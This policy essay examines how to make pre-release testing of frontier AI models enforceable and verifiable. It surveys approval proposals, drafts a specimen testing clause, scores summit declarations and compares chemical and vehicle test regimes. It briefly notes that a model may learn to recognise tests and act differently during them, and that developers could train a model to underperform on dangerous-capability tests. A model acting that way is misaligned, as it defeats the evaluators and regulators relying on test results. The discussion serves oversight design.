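| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A missing evaluation is itself a ground for action |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Lateness alone is no ground for blocking |
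| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors | The commerce secretary | No decision has to come before release |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The government, if the developer does not follow the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |

These are all proposals. Trump's executive order of June 2026 states that its voluntary scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

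#### Delay

Sexton supports mandatory vetting but concedes that agencies can be slow. New frontier models appear every few months, whereas the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. A delay also keeps a useful model from people who would use it for defence, such as to fix security flaws.

A deadline solves part of the problem of slow reviews. The American AI Security Act allows 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. But under both that bill and OpenAI's plan, the developer can go ahead if the review misses its deadline, so the protection is weakest when the evaluators have the most work. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first, which would reduce the harm from a slow review.

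Funding matters as much as the wording of the rule. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. On the current budget, a strict deadline would probably lead to many automatic approvals.

#### Capture and political pressure

Companies can come to influence the bodies that evaluate them. CAISI would need to hire people from AI companies and, under OpenAI's plan, would develop methods with those companies. Khan warns that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry would in effect let industry regulate itself. Developers may also pay the private auditors who evaluate them.

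Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its position. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers that exceed the EU's training-compute threshold and are also large, with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. Small companies would be exempt, but a growing one would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor.

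There are partial remedies. CAISI could publish its methods and keep the final say over them, and a common fund could pay auditors. Anthropic's framework also suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random, so that developers cannot choose the most lenient.

A president could also use an approval law to punish a company he dislikes. The Fable 5 directive shows that this risk exists even without such a law. A statute that listed the permitted grounds, required equal treatment and allowed a quick appeal would give a developer more protection than it had in June.

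#### Competition with China

Some argue that China will catch up if American companies have to wait for approval and Chinese companies do not. AISI found that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind leading closed ones on cyber tasks. Taking that as a rough measure of the American lead, a 30-day review would use up about 15 to 25 per cent of it, and a 60-day review about 30 to 50 per cent.

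Delaying a model's release is a real drawback, but the developer can keep training its next model during the review, so the delays need not add up from one model to the next. The objection is much stronger against a rule that also stops a company from using a new model internally, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. Yet such a rule would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines "deploy" to cover only making a model available to third parties, and excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A review tied to that definition would slow research little, but it would come too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

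## Writing a testing commitment that can be checked

Courts may have to apply a bill like the FRONTIER Act, so it has to define "deploy". The summit declarations were not written for courts to apply, and they leave most of their terms undefined.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment, can impose conditions on a deal, and by law those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, a CFIUS negotiator applies that standard to the White House Accord. In the Accord, the companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" put controls in place. The negotiator would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.

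The accord ends with firmer language. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of the document, includes the line "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the stronger verb helps little, because "this" refers to "robust" controls and an unnamed auditor.

### Twelve terms

Two parties can judge whether a developer has kept a promise to test if they have settled twelve points in advance. For each point, the table lists the main options and what a reluctant developer could do if the agreement left it out.

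| Term | Main options | Evasion if the agreement omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A training-compute threshold, a capability score or a list of models | Deny that the model is a "frontier" model |
| Triggering event | First use outside the test team, first customer, public launch, major update | Call a public release "experimental" |
| Harms | Specific scenarios, or broad fields such as cyberattacks | Test for offensive language and skip cyberattacks |
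| Kinds of test | Capability, uplift, safeguards, propensity, or a safety case | Offer a quiz in place of an attack on the safeguards |
| Minimum rigour | Number of attempts, computing budget, expert hours, or a rule for when to stop | Make ten attempts with a small token limit |
| Tester and access | Developer, paid third party or government institute, with shallow or deep access | Show a friendly contractor only the filtered product |
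| Timing | Minimum working days with the final version | Hand over the model three days before launch |
| Containment | No internet, a filtered connection or live monitoring, and a rule on who pays for damage | Refuse a test as too dangerous, or disown the damage it causes |
| Reporting | Full report to governments, public summary, entry in a register | Publish the good results only |
| Consequence | Pass mark, threshold, safety case, or publication alone | Publish a bad result and release the model anyway |
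| Verification | Signed statement, inspection of records, repeat tests | Test a weaker version |
| Revision | Fixed review dates, a committee that can amend, an expiry date | Keep using tests that have stopped measuring anything |

It is hard to decide which models a testing commitment should cover. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, whereas they know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start. He describes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects the figure to rise. GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so it would count as a frontier model under the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but not under the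 higher one.

A compute threshold will miss dangerous models if developers find ways to get the same capability from less compute, and Belfield accepts that large improvements of this kind would undercut his proposals. Distilling a large model into a small one causes the same problem. An agreement could add the compute used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total, or also cover any model that scores above a set level on capability tests.

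Belfield would also set the triggering event much earlier than the summit texts do. Developers would notify the government before a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval to begin. That would cover internal use, where the Hugging Face attack started, but regulators would be judging a model that did not yet exist.

Some of the twelve terms have to come before others. A critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, on the Institute for Security and Technology's website, argues that the blueprint's duties form a sequence whose early steps are missing. For example, nobody can compare transparency reports until someone has decided what goes into them. Negotiators could set a date for each preparatory step, which the Paris Call does not do for its common framework.

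### The Bletchley sentence, with numbers

In the 2023 statement published by the UK government, the participants agreed that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The example clause below rewrites that sentence for two governments and one kind of harm. Negotiators could reasonably choose other numbers.

1. *Models covered.* This clause applies to every general-purpose model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, counting the training of any model that the developer copied, extended or distilled to make it.
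2. *Triggering event.* An evaluator shall complete the tests before anyone outside the developer's training and testing teams first uses the model, and shall repeat them six months later.
3. *Harm.* The tests shall measure whether the model can take over a company's computer network, and how hard it is to make the finished product help with such an attack.
4. *Kinds of test.* The evaluator shall run a capability evaluation with the safeguards off and an attack on the safeguards of the finished product.
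5. *Minimum rigour.* The model shall make ten attempts at each of 30 simulated networks that the developer has not seen, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Ten specialists shall attack the safeguards for 1,600 hours in total, or until they find a serious failure, meaning an attack that gets usable answers to at least 40 of 50 forbidden requests.
6. *Tester and access.* Both governments shall approve the evaluator, which shall have no other business with the developer. The developer shall provide the final version, with safeguards on and off, and the model's written reasoning.
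7. *Timing.* The evaluator shall have that version for at least 20 working days before first use.
8. *Containment.* The capability evaluation shall run without an internet connection, in an environment that someone other than its builder has checked. The evaluator shall review all transcripts within seven days, and shall tell both governments about any attack on an outside system within 24 hours of finding it. The developer shall pay for damage to outsiders.
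9. *Reporting.* Within five working days of finishing, the evaluator shall send both governments the result of every attempt and publish a summary that lists anything it has withheld.
10. *Consequence.* If the model takes over the network in 30 or more of the 300 attempts, the developer shall not publish its weights, and shall not let anyone outside the two teams use it until specialists have completed the 1,600 hours without a serious failure.
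11. *Verification.* Before the tests, the developer shall give both governments a digital fingerprint of the model file. Inspectors may later choose 60 answers at random and watch the model produce them again.
12. *Revision.* A committee of both governments shall review the numbers every six months. If it cannot agree, the existing numbers stay in force.

Most of the cost would be the specialists' time. The 300 attempts would cost about $3,000 at the average of $10 that AISI paid per cyber run, while the specialists' 1,600 hours would cost $240,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If the specialists found no serious failure, the result would support the claim that a similar team needs more than about 530 hours on average to find one, which is about three months of one person's work. A government worried about a well-funded criminal group might want several times as much testing.

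### One release under both texts

Suppose a developer finishes a model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. On 2 March its whole staff starts using the model. From 9 March, an evaluator approved by both governments has access to the final version for 12 working days. The model takes over the network in 41 of 300 attempts. Ten specialists attack the safeguards for 960 hours and find no serious failure. The developer releases the product on 30 March, and the evaluator repeats the tests in September.

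Under the Bletchley sentence, the developer says that tests took place before and after deployment, as promised. A critic replies that deployment began on 2 March, when staff got the model, so the first tests came too late. The critic adds that 12 days was too short and that 41 takeovers should have stopped the release. The developer answers that the participants set no minimum period and named no result that would stop a release. Both readings fit the sentence, so an arbitrator would have no basis for choosing between them.

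The developer has broken four points of the specimen clause. Its staff used the model before the tests, the evaluator had 12 days instead of 20, and the specialists worked 960 of their 1,600 hours. After 41 takeovers, the developer also released the product without the completed safeguard test that point 10 requires. Each finding rests on a date or a count in the records, so nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous.

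A developer can also satisfy the clause. If this developer had kept the model within its two teams and waited eight more working days, and the specialists had still found nothing, it could have released the same product with the same 41 takeovers and kept its promise.

A finding on compliance still doesn't establish the model's true success rate. If attempts were independent, a model with a true success rate of 9 per cent would reach 30 takeovers about 30 per cent of the time, and its developer could fairly complain of bad luck. The parties could also argue about what makes an answer "usable", but they could narrow that dispute by agreeing on a set of graded examples beforehand.

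### How the existing texts score

The next table scores five texts on each of the twelve terms. A 2 means an outsider with the records could tell whether a party had complied. A 1 means the text addresses the term but leaves it to somebody's judgement. A 0 means the text omits the term or is so loose that almost any conduct would satisfy it. The EU Code's scores take into account the AI Act powers that back it. The scores measure how easily someone could check a promise, so a weak promise can score well.

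The full text of the Paris Call, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments and nine companies. The first press reports counted ten companies and six governments, leaving out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration's testing commitment is also weaker than the French communiqué suggested. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in ways consistent with their existing practices.

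| Term | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | Paris Call | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 1: "frontier", undefined | 1: compared with the best models | 1: "frontier", undefined | 1: "frontier", undefined | 2: presumption above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
| Triggering event | 1: "deployed", undefined | 1: "deployment", undefined | 1: training and deployment, no event | 1: whole "lifecycle", no event | 2: placing on the EU market |
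| Harms | 1: broad fields | 1: severe risks, as each company sees them | 1: "areas like" cybersecurity | 1: named fields, no scenarios | 2: four named risks, with written scenarios |
| Kinds of test | 0: evaluations or "other appropriate measures" | 1: red-teaming, the rest open | 0: monitoring, no test named | 1: internal red-teaming, the rest open | 1: adversarial tests, the rest open |
| Minimum rigour | 0: none | 0: none | 0: only "robust" controls | 0: standards still to come | 1: validity and reproducibility, no numbers |
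| Tester and access | 1: outside tests, access unstated | 0: a company may involve nobody | 1: an auditor, for the controls | 1: outsiders "where appropriate" | 1: outsiders, with exceptions |
| Timing | 0: no minimum period | 0: no minimum period | 0: no minimum period | 0: no minimum period | 1: 20 working days, as a guide |
| Containment | 0: absent | 0: absent | 1: no hacking "in unintended ways" | 1: means of shutting models down | 1: isolation as a security duty |
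| Reporting | 1: governments share if "appropriate" | 1: public, except sensitive details | 1: to a board committee | 1: non-sensitive findings | 2: a report on each model to the AI Office |
| Consequence | 0: none | 1: no release above the company's own limit | 1: the company fixes "issues" | 0: no result triggers anything | 1: no release above the company's own limit |
| Verification | 0: nobody checks | 0: nobody checks | 1: an auditor the company picks | 1: national authorities, powers unstated | 2: the Commission can demand records and run tests |
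| Revision | 1: standards "in due course" | 2: changes allowed, with public reasons | 1: companies "will meet regularly" | 1: methods must "keep pace" | 2: yearly review of each company's framework |
| Total out of 24 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Across the four political texts, only the Seoul rule on how a company may change its promise scores a 2. An outsider can easily check whether a company published its reasons for rewriting its policy, but would find it much harder to check whether the company had kept the old one.

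The White House Accord has no outside tests of models, while the Paris Call, which reaches the same total, has no consequence for a bad result. The Paris Call's signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this imposes no requirement on developers in countries whose authorities have done neither.

The incidents of summer 2026 affected the drafting. The two older political texts do not cover containment. In September, the American companies promised to ensure that their models do not break into other systems, and the developers in Paris promised ways to shut models down even during training and internal use. Neither group agreed on how to contain a test.

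Another scorer could easily change several of these marks by a point. The EU Code would still rank first, since it is nine points ahead of the next best text. But even the Code sets no minimum number of attempts, hours or tokens, so a developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether a test under it was serious.

### Chemicals and cars

Governments already accept one another's test results for many products. The oldest comparable system for safety data covers chemicals. Since 1981, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, have had to accept safety data from one another's laboratories. The laboratory must have used an OECD test guideline, which sets out a method step by step, and followed the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice. Non-members such as India, Brazil and South Africa have joined the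 system.

Good Laboratory Practice governs how a laboratory works and sets no limit on how toxic a chemical may be. One named person is responsible for each study and approves a written plan before it starts. The laboratory records exactly what substance it tested, keeps the raw data, and has separate staff check the work. National inspectors visit laboratories and audit finished studies. The principles followed scandals of the 1970s in which American laboratories had faked animal tests, so they were written on the assumption that some testers would cheat.

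Countries in the system accept the data but make their own decisions. French regulators may ban a pesticide that Canadian regulators allow, even though both rely on the same rat study. This separation would suit AI, because governments could agree on what a model did in a test without first agreeing on how much danger is acceptable.

Two United Nations agreements on vehicles place different obligations on their members. Under the 1958 agreement, a national authority approves a type of vehicle or part, such as a headlamp, after tests under a common regulation. Other countries that apply the same regulation must then accept the approval. The United States never joined, partly because its carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government checks them afterwards. The 1998 agreement accommodates both systems. Its members write common technical regulations by consensus, and those that vote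 for a regulation must start the process of adopting it at home. Members do not have to accept each other's approvals.

The United States and China both belong to the 1998 agreement, and neither belongs to the 1958 one. They have not agreed to accept each other's approvals of headlamps, so they are unlikely to accept each other's tests of frontier AI. Common methods that each government applies to its own companies look more realistic. Members of the Network could go further among themselves. According to a United Nations transcript, Costa Rica has proposed that countries agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classes and multilingual evaluation methods before a dialogue in 2027, while working towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification.

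The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A chemical stays the same between testing and sale, but an AI developer may change its product every two weeks. Specialists usually spend years validating a chemical test in several laboratories before it becomes an OECD guideline, while the Network's institutes have run only three joint exercises. Transcripts and elicitation methods from AI tests can also help a competitor a lot, which detailed toxicity data rarely do.

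Chemicals cannot recognise a test, but cars can be designed to. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. European regulators responded by adding measurements on the road. The nearest AI equivalent is monitoring models in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers had written the test-detecting software deliberately, so investigators could find it and prosecutors could charge people. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably find where it does so.

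Commercial incentives also differ. Chemical and car companies want countries to accept each other's test results because they would otherwise have to repeat expensive tests in every market. Few governments require any test before an AI release, so AI developers have few repeat tests to avoid. Belfield suggests creating a different incentive by letting only countries with a certified system of regulation import the most advanced AI chips. That might persuade countries that depend on imported chips, but it would have much less effect on the United States, which controls much of the supply, or on China, which already faces export controls and has built up its own industry in response.

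### The case for vague wording

A serious argument for broadly worded agreements is that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* warns. The history of token budgets supports this. A treaty that fixed the budget at 1 million tokens, which seemed enough in 2025, would soon have required misleading tests.

Companies would also have good reason to game a fixed test. If an agreement named a benchmark, they could train their models for it, and scores would no longer show what those models can do on other tasks. If the benchmark tested for a dangerous ability, they could train a model to do badly.

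Broad texts may also attract more signatories. Stubb, the Finnish president, would personally like an institution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the institution's form open in the Call for Control to avoid putting off states with doubts about the UN, and he hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also leaves specifics open. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026 but does not propose any.

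The evidence that vaguer commitments attract more signatures is mixed. Sixty-one countries signed the 2025 Paris statement, which committed nobody to test anything, while nine governments signed the more detailed Paris Call, though Macron invited far fewer participants the second time. However, HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement, which it said lacked "practical clarity". Britain did sign the Paris Call. Vagueness has not brought in the United States or China in 2026 either, since neither signed the Call for Control or the Paris Call.

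The precision that supporters of a broad text usually expect to follow often arrives late. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Paris Call still has no shared risk limits, two and a half years after companies agreed at Seoul to set thresholds. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc that the declaration lacks teeth.

### Keeping precise terms up to date

Negotiators could put the lasting duties in a short treaty and the numbers in technical annexes. The 1958 vehicle agreement works this way, with well over a hundred regulations attached to a fairly short main text. Members can amend a regulation by a four-fifths vote, but the amendment fails if more than a fifth of the countries applying that regulation object within six months.

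Six months is fast for a treaty but too slow to keep up with AI. If time horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, they grow by a factor of about 2.4 in that time. An AI annex would need a quicker procedure, perhaps with changes taking effect after 30 days unless a party objects. In an agreement between two rivals, though, either could block every change. Under the specimen clause, the old numbers would then stay in force, which would favour whichever side wanted weaker tests.

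Negotiators could avoid some amendments by writing rules instead of fixed numbers. Rather than set a budget of 50 million tokens, they could require the evaluator to keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two percentage points to the score. Such a rule would have raised the budget automatically when newer models began to benefit from larger ones. It would also make the cost harder to predict, so the parties would probably want an upper limit, which would also need revising.

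Keeping test items private only partly prevents gaming. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record the questions as the evaluator asks them, so a set may stay private for only one test, and replacing it could cost millions of dollars. Evaluators could draw a small sample from a large pool each time, or they could forbid the developer to keep records and inspect its systems to check. A foreign government would also have to trust items it had not seen. Each side could write half of the items and exchange digital fingerprints of the files before the test, then reveal retired items to show that nobody had swapped in easier ones.

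The rules of a test need to be public even if the questions are not. Trump's June order required officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, and they met the deadline. The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework, Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that had not been briefed might then have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read. A coalition asked for the framework's release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed it to write law and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews models. Another country could not judge an American result under the framework without knowing what the reviewers had to do.

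Process standards last longest because duties to fix the test plan in advance, identify the model and keep every transcript do not depend on how capable models are. Inspectors can check compliance from records, as they do in chemical laboratories. Most of the Network's eight principles are process standards, so its members could probably agree on a binding version of them sooner than on any score.

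A laboratory can follow every such rule and still run a test that is far too easy, so the agreement's annexes would also need to set a minimum level of effort. The agreement would also need to specify what happens when testing shows that a model is dangerous. In the chemical system, national regulators decide how to act on the data, and most can legally ban a product. Few governments have that power over AI models, so an agreement copied from the chemical one would give them reliable evidence about a dangerous model but, in most countries, no clear authority to keep it off the market.
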